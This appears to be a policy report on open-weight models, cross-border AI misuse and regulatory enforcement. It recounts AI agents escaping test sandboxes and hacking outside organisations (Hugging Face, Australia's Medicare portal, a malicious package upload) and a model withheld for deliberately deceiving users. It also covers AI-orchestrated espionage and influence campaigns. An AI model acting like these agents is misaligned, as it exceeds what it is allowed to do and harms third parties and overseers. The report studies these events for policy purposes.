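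Four months may be enough for a browser that updates itself, but it is probably too short for a hospital with old equipment that it cannot easily take out of service. In The Next Web's report, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. A restriction is therefore most useful if the government has already decided who will get early access and which systems they will repair first.

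Defenders also keep some advantage after the open model is released, because the best closed models have improved by then. Mantell and Stewart report that in October the best closed models scored 171 on Epoch's hacking index, while GLM-5.3 scored 160. But this advantage helps only organisations that can get access to the closed models.

### The case for publishing weights, and the case against

Local control is the most practical benefit of open weights. An organisation can run the model on its own machines without sending data to the developer, and nobody can change or withdraw the model later. A business that ran an open-weight model on its own servers would have lost nothing if the developer's government had issued an order like the one in June. Hugging Face, which depends on open models for its business, adds that governments can adapt them to local data under national law. SiliconANGLE's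 *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that the company itself turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2 during an attack on its systems after a closed commercial model refused to help.

Open models also serve people whom large companies neglect. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which strongly favours openness, cites a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little or no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa can diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal.

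Open models are also attractive because they cost less. A long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

Outside researchers can examine open weights directly, and some of AISI's own safety research requires this. But they cannot learn everything about how a developer made a model from its weights. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included the full training-data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Open weights also give a country only limited independence. A country that builds its public services on Qwen can keep the version it has, but it depends on Alibaba, or on its own engineers, for a better one.

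The main argument against releasing models openly is that a release is permanent. AISI warns that if the model has dangerous abilities, the risk of misuse is permanent too. Papadatos concludes that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

It is harder to say how dangerous the current models are. In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with advanced hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this warning with a joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July. In 41 tasks that involved exploiting known flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which was to run any code the attacker wanted. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it in 20 tasks on average. In the 32-step simulated attack, NIST, the American standards agency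 that includes CAISI, found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5.

Brockman's company sells closed models, and in July the test results were a good reason to discount such warnings. The test results are a weaker reason now that Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched a leading closed model from June.

The two cases are largely about different models. A cassava app is of almost no use to an attacker, and most downloads are of small models. The cases conflict most over the few most capable models released each year, which are also the ones a government would want as a substitute for an American service. There is a strong case for testing those models before publication, because nobody can correct a mistake afterwards, but American policy does not require it. Mozilla says Washington debated a ban on open weights over the summer and decided against one, and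 The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework does not appear to cover open models so far.

### Whether China will keep publishing

An American ban would have stopped only American developers, and the most capable open models come from China. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government could certainly stop its companies from publishing weights, but has so far decided that the benefits outweigh the risks.

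Open releases have brought Chinese technology into products around the world and put pressure on American companies' prices. They also suit developers that lack chips, because others supply the computing to run a published model. Luong describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which lead to wider use. She considers it an open question whether China prefers this strategy or adopted it in response to American chip controls.

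In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, called on countries to "encourage open source and openness", which some observers took as a promise to keep publishing models. Webster thinks they overlooked the rest of the speech, in which Xi also called for stronger risk awareness and "controllability", and for better measures against loss of control. In Webster's reading, the government wants both development and security and has not decided how to balance them.

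He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a ban, because China already monitors its internet closely and the largest models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. A serious cyberattack on Chinese systems could change the government's mind, as could evidence that a model had helped someone create a dangerous pathogen. Even then, officials might let developers keep publishing but order them to remove hazardous material from the training data or strengthen refusals. They may also expect American companies, whose models are ahead, to run into new dangers first, giving China time to react.

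Companies may stop publishing their top models for commercial reasons before the government intervenes. Earlier in 2026, Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only as a hosted service, which Webster attributes mainly to the company's large cloud business. Alibaba went back to publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8.

Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service in October and published the weights in November. Z.ai had also announced GLM-5.3 before publishing it. These intervals give a government a chance to test a model and stop its release, but they have lasted only weeks.

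A Chinese ban on releasing open-weight models would slow the spread of new abilities but not stop it. Raschka found that on 3 December the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, while China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If only American developers had released open-weight models, the lag in general ability that day would have been about six months instead of three. The lag would grow much longer only if the United States, China and any other country whose developers could catch up all restricted releases.

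## Misuse and accidents that begin in one country and do harm in another

Many of the documented cases of cross-border AI misuse involve hosted models, partly because providers can see what their customers do. The public record therefore comes largely from the providers, who choose which cases to publish and often leave out the victims' names.

### Influence campaigns

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The news site The Record described them in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America as a front, and its local staff apparently did not know who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread so widely that officials issued denials. The Iranian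 operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets ran nearly 100 articles under those names. Their AI-written social media comments seem to have attracted little attention.

OpenAI could stop the Russian operators from using those accounts, but it had no power over the research centre. Only the country where the centre operated could search its office or freeze its bank account, and the authorities there would first need evidence of a crime. Publishing a misleading article is legal in many places, and staff who were deceived may have done nothing wrong.

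OpenAI had already found a similar arrangement in August. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), a group of accounts from Russia promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reports that the operators used VPNs to get round OpenAI's restrictions and falsely attributed research to real academics. In both cases an institute in a third country made the material look independent of Russia.

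### Espionage and theft

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used its Claude models. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators targeted about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Claude did most of the work, and people stepped in at a small number of decision points. Over the next ten days, Anthropic closed the operators' accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and gave information to the authorities.

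The ban ended the group's access to Claude, but it could not recover stolen data or stop the group from using another model. Anthropic did not name the victims, so outsiders cannot tell how much harm each country suffered. Outsiders also have to rely on the company's judgement that the Chinese state was behind the operation.

The Binance theft was much larger, and AI played a much smaller part in it. On or about 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Radcliffe quotes the FBI's finding that North Korea was responsible (*FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). The exchange closed for several days and replaced the stolen coins from its reserves (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

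Binance traced the start of the operation to June. The hackers used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to get into two engineers' computers. On 20 October they used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help them reach two more. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that only the use of the AI tool was new. The other steps, such as reusing stolen passwords, were familiar, and "none of it required a model".

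The hackers may still have used AI elsewhere, for example to prepare the interview, but Segal's argument makes the theft weak evidence that AI has given foreign criminals new powers. North Korean hackers were already stealing huge sums. Greig cites an estimate by Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, of more than $13 billion in losses since 2021. A ban on supplying AI models to North Korea would not have blocked the one AI tool known to have played a part, because it belonged to the victim.

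| Case | Operators | AI provider and servers | Victims or audience | Who detected or traced it | Arrests reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian influence campaign, reported October 2026 | Russian, with a front centre in Latin America | OpenAI, United States; country of servers not given | Readers of the faked documents; countries not given | OpenAI | None |
| Iranian influence campaign, reported October 2026 | Iranian | OpenAI, United States; country of servers not given | Readers of about a dozen outlets | OpenAI | None |
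| Espionage, September 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group | Anthropic, United States; country of servers not given | About 30 organisations in several countries | Anthropic | None |
| Binance theft, October 2026 | North Korean group, according to the FBI | Binance's internal tool; location not given | Binance, which covered the stolen coins | FBI and US Secret Service | None |

OpenAI and Anthropic can close an account from their headquarters wherever the request was processed, so the missing server locations make little difference to the bans. The locations would matter to a foreign police force that needed a court order for the records.

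### Why investigations stall at borders

Investigators first try to work out who carried out an attack, which is called attribution. They can look for reused tools, payment details, internet addresses and the hours when the operators were active. VPNs and false identities obscure some of these clues. Binance's attackers also destroyed their tools and traces as they went, according to its chief executive, Richard Teng.

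Attributing a theft to a group is easier than identifying the people who carried it out. The FBI publicly blamed the North Korean group TraderTraitor within days of the theft, but a criminal trial needs a defendant and proof of what that defendant did. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly hands stolen funds to Chinese money launderers in return for a lump sum or a percentage. Investigators who trace the funds may then be watching people in a different country who had no part in the break-in.

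Evidence is often in yet another country. Suppose police in Brazil want an American provider's records of who used an account. They normally send a request through their government to the US Justice Department, which checks it against American law. A prosecutor may then have to ask a judge for an order, and the records return to Brazil through the same offices. If the records lead to a VPN company in Romania, the police have to start again there. A review group appointed by President Obama reported in *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (2013) that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. By then, a provider may have deleted its logs unless someone asked it early to preserve them.

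Britain and Australia have agreements with the United States that let their investigators send some orders for data directly to American providers. These agreements save time when the evidence is in a friendly country, but they do not help investigators obtain a computer in an uncooperative one, such as North Korea.

Even with complete evidence, prosecutors may be unable to bring a suspect in another country to trial. Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of Russian citizens, and a government that directed an attack has no reason to hand over the people who carried it out. Prosecutors can still file charges and hope that the suspect travels to a country that will make an arrest.

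International cooperation can identify attackers without leading to their arrest. SecurityWeek's *FBI Blames North Korea for $308M Cryptocurrency Hack* (2024) reports that the FBI and Japan's National Police Agency worked together in 2024 to trace a $308 million theft from the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin to a group called TraderTraitor. The hackers had used a fake pre-employment test. Two years later, the group was still active and still able to deceive a target with a fake job interview.

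### How fast providers and courts can act

A provider can close an account on suspicion, under terms the customer accepted, without knowing the customer's real name or asking another government for permission. Anthropic dealt with the accounts in the espionage case faster than a government would probably have answered a foreign request for evidence. However, the provider has to notice the misuse first, and it can cut off an honest customer without a hearing.

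Bans also leave the operators free to return. OpenAI described a Russian operation called "Stop News" in October 2024. A year later it banned more of the operation's accounts, this time for producing material aimed at Africa and the United Kingdom. According to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), the operators also made videos with other companies' AI tools and posted them on YouTube. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such groups may use different models at different stages, so one provider may see only a fragment of an operation.

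Providers can partly compensate by sharing what they find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic reports passing intelligence to authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate. Such sharing is voluntary, and it does nothing about an operator who has switched to a downloaded open-weight model.

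Payment companies can act just as quickly. The US Secret Service said it began working with the cryptocurrency industry within minutes of the Binance theft to freeze stolen coins. By 2 November, companies had frozen about $3 billion, almost half the total. The thieves moved the rest through about 12,000 digital wallets, sending funds to a new one every 25 seconds. Several trading platforms argued that they could not block anyone's transactions because they were decentralised.

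A court could never have kept up with those transfers, but it can force an unwilling witness to produce documents, order compensation or send someone to prison, which a provider cannot. These powers are most useful against defendants whose addresses are known, such as the developers in the accident cases below.

### Accidents during testing

In these cases, developers were testing or training AI agents, which are models connected to software that lets them carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents entered real systems without permission, although nobody had asked them to attack an outside organisation.

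The largest known incident was the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Afterwards, two staff members of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI. METR (2026) focused mainly on events between 7 and 13 July. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found that about 700 OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The agents were trying to find out how to pass a hacking test.

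The newspaper reports that the attack lasted six days, while California's lawyers say it lasted about two and a half. The longer figure may refer to the whole period METR examined. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

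Both companies are American. Hugging Face has users worldwide, so the incident could easily have harmed someone abroad. The evidence does not show that it did, and the owners of the five datasets do not appear to be publicly known.

The clearest cross-border accident happened in Australia. On 18 June, an internal OpenAI model assigned to research public health spending got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened public and non-public files. Hall reports in *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said no personal information was exposed. Smalley and Greig (2026) add in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI's agents also breached the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and the Victorian Department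 of Health.

The Australian government learned of this late. OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August, while reviewing earlier tests because of the Hugging Face attack. It did not notify Medicare until 10 September, when it sent an email to a general government inbox. Albanese made the incident public on 23 September, and OpenAI apologised six days later. The company said it had wanted to investigate first and give a full account, but accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

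The notification also had to cross a border, and it seems not to have gone through an established channel. Albanese complained that OpenAI had bypassed the official route for reporting cybersecurity problems. Part of the delay may also have been on the Australian side. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays and worries in Canberra.

Anthropic's cases are harder to tie to particular countries. On 30 July, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models had reached the internet through an outside supplier's test environment. By September, the total it reported had risen to four. Anthropic had told the models that they were in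 a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. The company judged that the models had recklessly discounted signs that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment. It signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

Smalley and Greig noted at the end of September that Anthropic had not named the organisations. Without knowing their names or countries, outsiders cannot tell whether these incidents crossed a border.

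In a separate incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online during testing by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). If the model harmed a third party, the institute and Anthropic might share the blame.

Meta and Google have confirmed similar accidents. CNN covered Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express covered Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). It is unclear whether any of the affected companies were outside the United States.

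| Incident | Who ran the model | Affected organisations | Shown to have crossed a border? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian government sites, June 2026 | OpenAI, United States | Medicare and two state bodies, Australia | Yes |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI, United States | Hugging Face, United States, and the owners of five datasets | No |
| Four test incidents, disclosed July to September 2026 | Anthropic, United States | Unnamed organisations | No |
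| Test of Claude Mythos 5, reported August 2026 | AI Security Institute, United Kingdom | Not established | Only in that Britain was testing an American model |
| Meta and Google tests, reported August and September 2026 | Meta and Google, United States | One company and three companies, locations unclear | No |

### How a local mistake spreads

The simplest route is an ordinary internet connection. An online test computer can reach a server in Canberra about as easily as one in the next building, so a model's search for data may extend across borders. Developers try to prevent this with a sandbox, an isolated environment in which a model can act without touching real systems. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned and gave its models stored copies of web pages instead. It also said its current monitoring would have detected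 the activity in Australia and called in staff.

A public software repository can spread a mistake much further. Programmers around the world use these sites to download ready-made components, called packages, and their computers often fetch updates automatically. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository. Anyone in any country could in principle have installed it until someone took it down. The harm depends on how many people install such a package, so removing it within an hour may prevent nearly all the damage.

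Some accidents start with a flaw in the model itself. When a provider updates a hosted model, customers everywhere may get the new version on the same day, so a flaw that testers missed can reach both a clinic in Brazil and a bank in Poland. Each country may then see only a few odd failures and mistake them for local problems. The provider can see the whole pattern much better and can restore the old version for everyone.

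A company can also hold back a faulty model. Smalley and Greig report that in late September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model tended to deceive users on purpose. The decision protected customers in every country without any action by foreign regulators. Those regulators also had no say in it, and would have had none if OpenAI had released the model.

### Who can act for a foreign victim

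Australia has a strong legal claim over a break-in to its government's computers, but it is less clear whom it could charge. Hacking offences usually require that a person knew the access was unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have told the model to enter the portal. An Australian inquiry will examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Albanese promised "legal consequences", but Hall points out that no court has yet dealt with this kind of hacking by an autonomous agent.

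The government also began an urgent review of whether its laws can deal with AI-related hacks (The News International, *Australia launches urgent AI governance review after OpenAI Medicare hack*, 2026). OpenAI agreed to send its chief strategy officer to appear before the Australian Parliament. It admitted to an inquiry that its initial responses "fell short" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). A company that wants to do business in Australia has good reason to answer Australian politicians' questions, but it might offer only an apology to a small country with few paying customers.

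Authorities in the developer's own country have much more direct power. Fifteen US states demanded answers from OpenAI in early August (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026), and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena for information three weeks later. California went furthest when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November.

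California Attorney General Bonta argues in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack on Hugging Face was entirely foreseeable. He alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, missed signs that they had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The company has admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

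OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that California's suit appeared to single out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also said that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The accidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google support his first point, but they do not establish whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

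The suit relies on two California laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances, which are activities that interfere with rights a community shares. Bonta is suing on behalf of the people of California, so Australia is not a party. The complaint mentions intrusions into foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, but only as part of the evidence that OpenAI's testing is dangerous.

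Foreign victims could still benefit from the court order Bonta is seeking, which would make OpenAI stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the danger to the public. If that led to better isolation of test environments, it would protect a government server in Melbourne as well as a hospital in Los Angeles. Australia is less likely to receive money. Bonta also seeks civil penalties, the return of improperly obtained money and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, but none of these is designed to compensate a foreign government for the cost of investigating a breach.

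The penalties may also be small. California's law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the suit names two parts of OpenAI. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both, the total would be $400,000, though it could find far more violations, for instance by counting each misled customer. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change its testing or give up profits would probably matter more.

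The suit came four months after the attack, and a judgment could take years. A lawsuit is slower than an account ban, but the defendant is in Bonta's own state, so he can ask a local judge to order it to produce documents. He complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. A foreign government would be unlikely to get more through a voluntary request. Its best option may be to give its evidence to a prosecutor like Bonta, who could decide not to prioritize harm abroad.

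### What one company or one state managed to stop

These cases suggest that AI harm can sometimes be contained even after it crosses borders. OpenAI and Anthropic each cut off the accounts they found without help from the countries where the operators lived. In the accident cases, the developers controlled the machines and could switch the agents off, but their main failure was not noticing the problem themselves or not noticing it soon enough. OpenAI took about two months to discover what its model had done in Australia, and it learned about the Hugging Face attack from the victim.

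The claim is much stronger for groups that a government supports or tolerates. "Stop News" came back after OpenAI exposed it. TraderTraitor kept stealing after two countries' police had identified it, and fast action by American agencies and private companies saved only about half of the Binance money. Anthropic cut off the accounts it found the espionage group using, but some of the break-ins had already succeeded.

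An American or British regulator could prevent many of the accidents by requiring developers to isolate dangerous tests, monitor them and report escapes promptly to the victims. It could do this without a treaty because the developers and testers are on its own territory. Australia cannot inspect a test environment in San Francisco, so for now its protection depends on what OpenAI chooses to do and what American authorities require.

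## What a national regulator can do about a foreign provider

A regulator cannot search an office in another country, but it can put pressure on a foreign AI company that wants customers, partners or property in the regulator's country. Its options range from sending written questions to banning the company from the market. Each works only if the company, or a local business that helps deliver its service, is within the regulator's reach and has something to lose.

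### The tools in order of force

| Tool | What it needs in order to work | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for information | A provider that wants good relations, or a penalty for silence | The provider refuses or sends only what suits it |
| Required local representative | A provider willing to appoint one | No appointment; a representative with no power over the company |
| Fine | Money, property or a subsidiary within reach | Nothing to seize |
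| Removal from app stores | A store operator with business in the country | Installed copies and the website still work |
| Blocking by internet providers | Legal power over those companies and a list of addresses to block | VPNs, new addresses |
| Exclusion from the market | A provider that obeys, or local resellers and customers to punish | Private users and intermediaries |

A regulator first needs information, because it rarely knows what happened inside a foreign company. A local representative gives the regulator an address in the country for official letters, so the provider cannot claim that none arrived. Collecting a fine is harder. If the provider has no money in the country, the regulator has to ask a foreign court for help, and American and British courts have traditionally refused to enforce another state's penalties.

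App stores and internet providers are easier for a regulator to reach than a foreign provider. Apple and Google can hide an app from customers in one country within hours. Internet providers often block a site by removing it from the directory that turns web addresses into numerical ones, but a user can switch to another directory or connect through a VPN. Excluding a provider from the market therefore depends mainly on users obeying the law, which a hospital or a bank will usually do but a student with a VPN may not.

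### Which foreign providers the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, combines several of these tools. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, it covers any provider that places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. It also covers providers and business users outside the EU if their AI system's output is used in the EU. A Canadian firm that uses AI to rank job applicants for an employer in Madrid could therefore fall under the Act even if it has no office or server in Europe. The market rule is a fairly ordinary use of territorial jurisdiction. The output rule is closer to the effects principle and will probably be harder to enforce.

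A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before offering a general-purpose model there. Under Article 54 of the AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), the representative must check that the provider has met its obligations, keep the technical documents for ten years and cooperate with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the Office why.

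That duty may give the Office an early warning, but it gives the Office few assets to seize. The Act's fines for general-purpose models fall on providers, and a representative may be a specialist firm that acts for many clients. Such a firm could hold all the required documents but none of the developer's money.

The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this class if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact. This could matter for distilled models, which may need less training of their own to reach a given ability.

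Providers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission and must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including through help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or loss of human control. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's general duties, including the duty to appoint a representative, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the additional duties still apply to open models with systemic risk. A Chinese developer that publishes a very large model for Europeans to download is therefore subject to these additional duties on paper.

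Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can do so if the provider breaks the rules, withholds or misstates information, ignores a required measure or refuses access to a model. It must hear the provider first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

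Suppose a developer has a turnover of €20 billion, of which €1 billion comes from the EU. The EU could fine it up to €600 million, or 60% of its annual sales there. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could owe €15 million, or 30% of its turnover. Because the calculation uses worldwide turnover, a company that earns less than 3% of its turnover in the EU could face a fine larger than its annual sales there, which gives it a reason to comply or to leave.

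In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone some of its other duties. The rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, now apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products from August 2028. The Canadian firm therefore has another year to prepare. The 10^25 presumption and the fines for general-purpose models did not change.

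The amendments also gave the AI Office sole authority, with some exceptions, over AI systems developed by the same corporate group as their underlying model and those embedded in very large online platforms and search engines. A foreign company that sells both a model and an assistant will therefore deal mainly with one regulator in Brussels. Many national authorities were not ready in any case. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

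### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, require safety measures, impose fines, and make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers if those are not enough.

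The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not name the companies. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler founded a firm that represents such providers and had found the Office very cooperative until the requests. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

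The Commission sharpened its tone in September, after the summer's accidents with AI agents. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. It had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

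Foreign providers have therefore had to answer questions, but by early December the Commission had not announced a fine, restriction or recall under the new powers.

It may also have picked a difficult first case. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and these accidents happened during tests. The exclusion does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape is not obviously one. The exclusion covers only the period before release, so it should not apply if the developer was testing a model it already sold.

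The European Commission says a provider's duties for an advanced model run from the start of its main training until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that there is no clear consensus on this, and noted that lawmakers built the AI Act around products placed on a market. The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the safety duties better, since some of the worst risks arise before release. But a recall has no effect on a model that is not yet on sale in Europe. To punish an accident in a San Francisco laboratory, the AI Office would have to fine the company and rely on it to pay because it wants to keep selling its other models.

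Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin sees a further weakness in restricting a single model, because the provider can say it has shut that model down and now uses another. He suggests requiring safety measures instead, such as cutting test systems off from the internet until the provider has fixed the problem. This would address the cause, but European officials would have to check remotely whether the company had complied.

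Regulators also depend on the company to tell them about accidents. Soares reports that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public store of software components. The AI Office now has a secure channel for whistleblowers (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026), through which an employee abroad could report things that no European inspector could find. The Office also needs staff to examine the evidence, and its evaluation unit had 36 when its enforcement powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

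### ChatGPT and DeepSeek in Italy

European regulators had already applied older laws to foreign AI companies. In March 2023, for example, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that the company had no clear legal basis for collecting personal data to train ChatGPT and did not check users' ages. OpenAI had no office in the EU but had appointed a representative there.

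OpenAI blocked Italian users and negotiated. About four weeks later it restored the service, after adding privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data, and an age check. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court. The Garante got its main changes quickly, without ordering any internet provider to block the service, because OpenAI wanted Italian customers and had to expect other European regulators to raise the same concerns.

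The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied programmers' work on the code-sharing site GitHub. They found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered, while interest in tools for getting round the block rose.

DeepSeek responded differently in January 2025. The Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot what personal data they collected and whether they stored it in China. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the answer completely insufficient and ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, which made it harder for new users to install but did not remove it from phones that already had it.

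The companies behind DeepSeek had a weak legal argument. EU data protection law covers foreign businesses that offer services, even free ones, to people in the EU, and DeepSeek had an app in the Italian app stores. But the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, had no subsidiary to fine and no subscription revenue to threaten, so it achieved very little despite its strong claim.

DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea a few weeks later. It appointed a local representative, admitted that it had partly neglected Korean law, and suspended new downloads while it made changes. The app returned in April. In January 2026 the company also settled a separate case with Italy's competition authority by promising clearer warnings that the chatbot can invent facts. So a provider that rejects one regulator's authority may still bargain with another, particularly if the requested change is easy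 to make.

### Clearview's unpaid fines

Clearview AI has shown that a company can ignore regulators for years if it does not need their market. The American firm copies photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a service for searching them. Between 2022 and 2024, data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France fined it €20 million each, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million. France added €5.2 million because Clearview had not obeyed the French authority's first decision. The total is €95.7 million, and none of the four authorities is known to have collected any of it.

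Clearview argued that EU law did not apply to it because it had no office or customers in the EU. The law covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU, so having no customers there is a poor defence. But it does make the law hard to enforce, because regulators have no sales to stop and no bank account to freeze. The Dutch authority said it would examine whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. Personal liability could at least make it risky for them to travel to Europe.

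Britain's fine of about £7.5 million against Clearview raised the question of jurisdiction most directly. A tribunal overturned it in 2023, mainly because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement and security bodies. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision. It held that Clearview's processing was related to monitoring people in Britain, and that serving foreign governments did not put a private company outside British data protection law. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide the remaining issues. The ruling is a useful precedent against other companies that collect data from abroad, but it did not result in any payment to the regulator.

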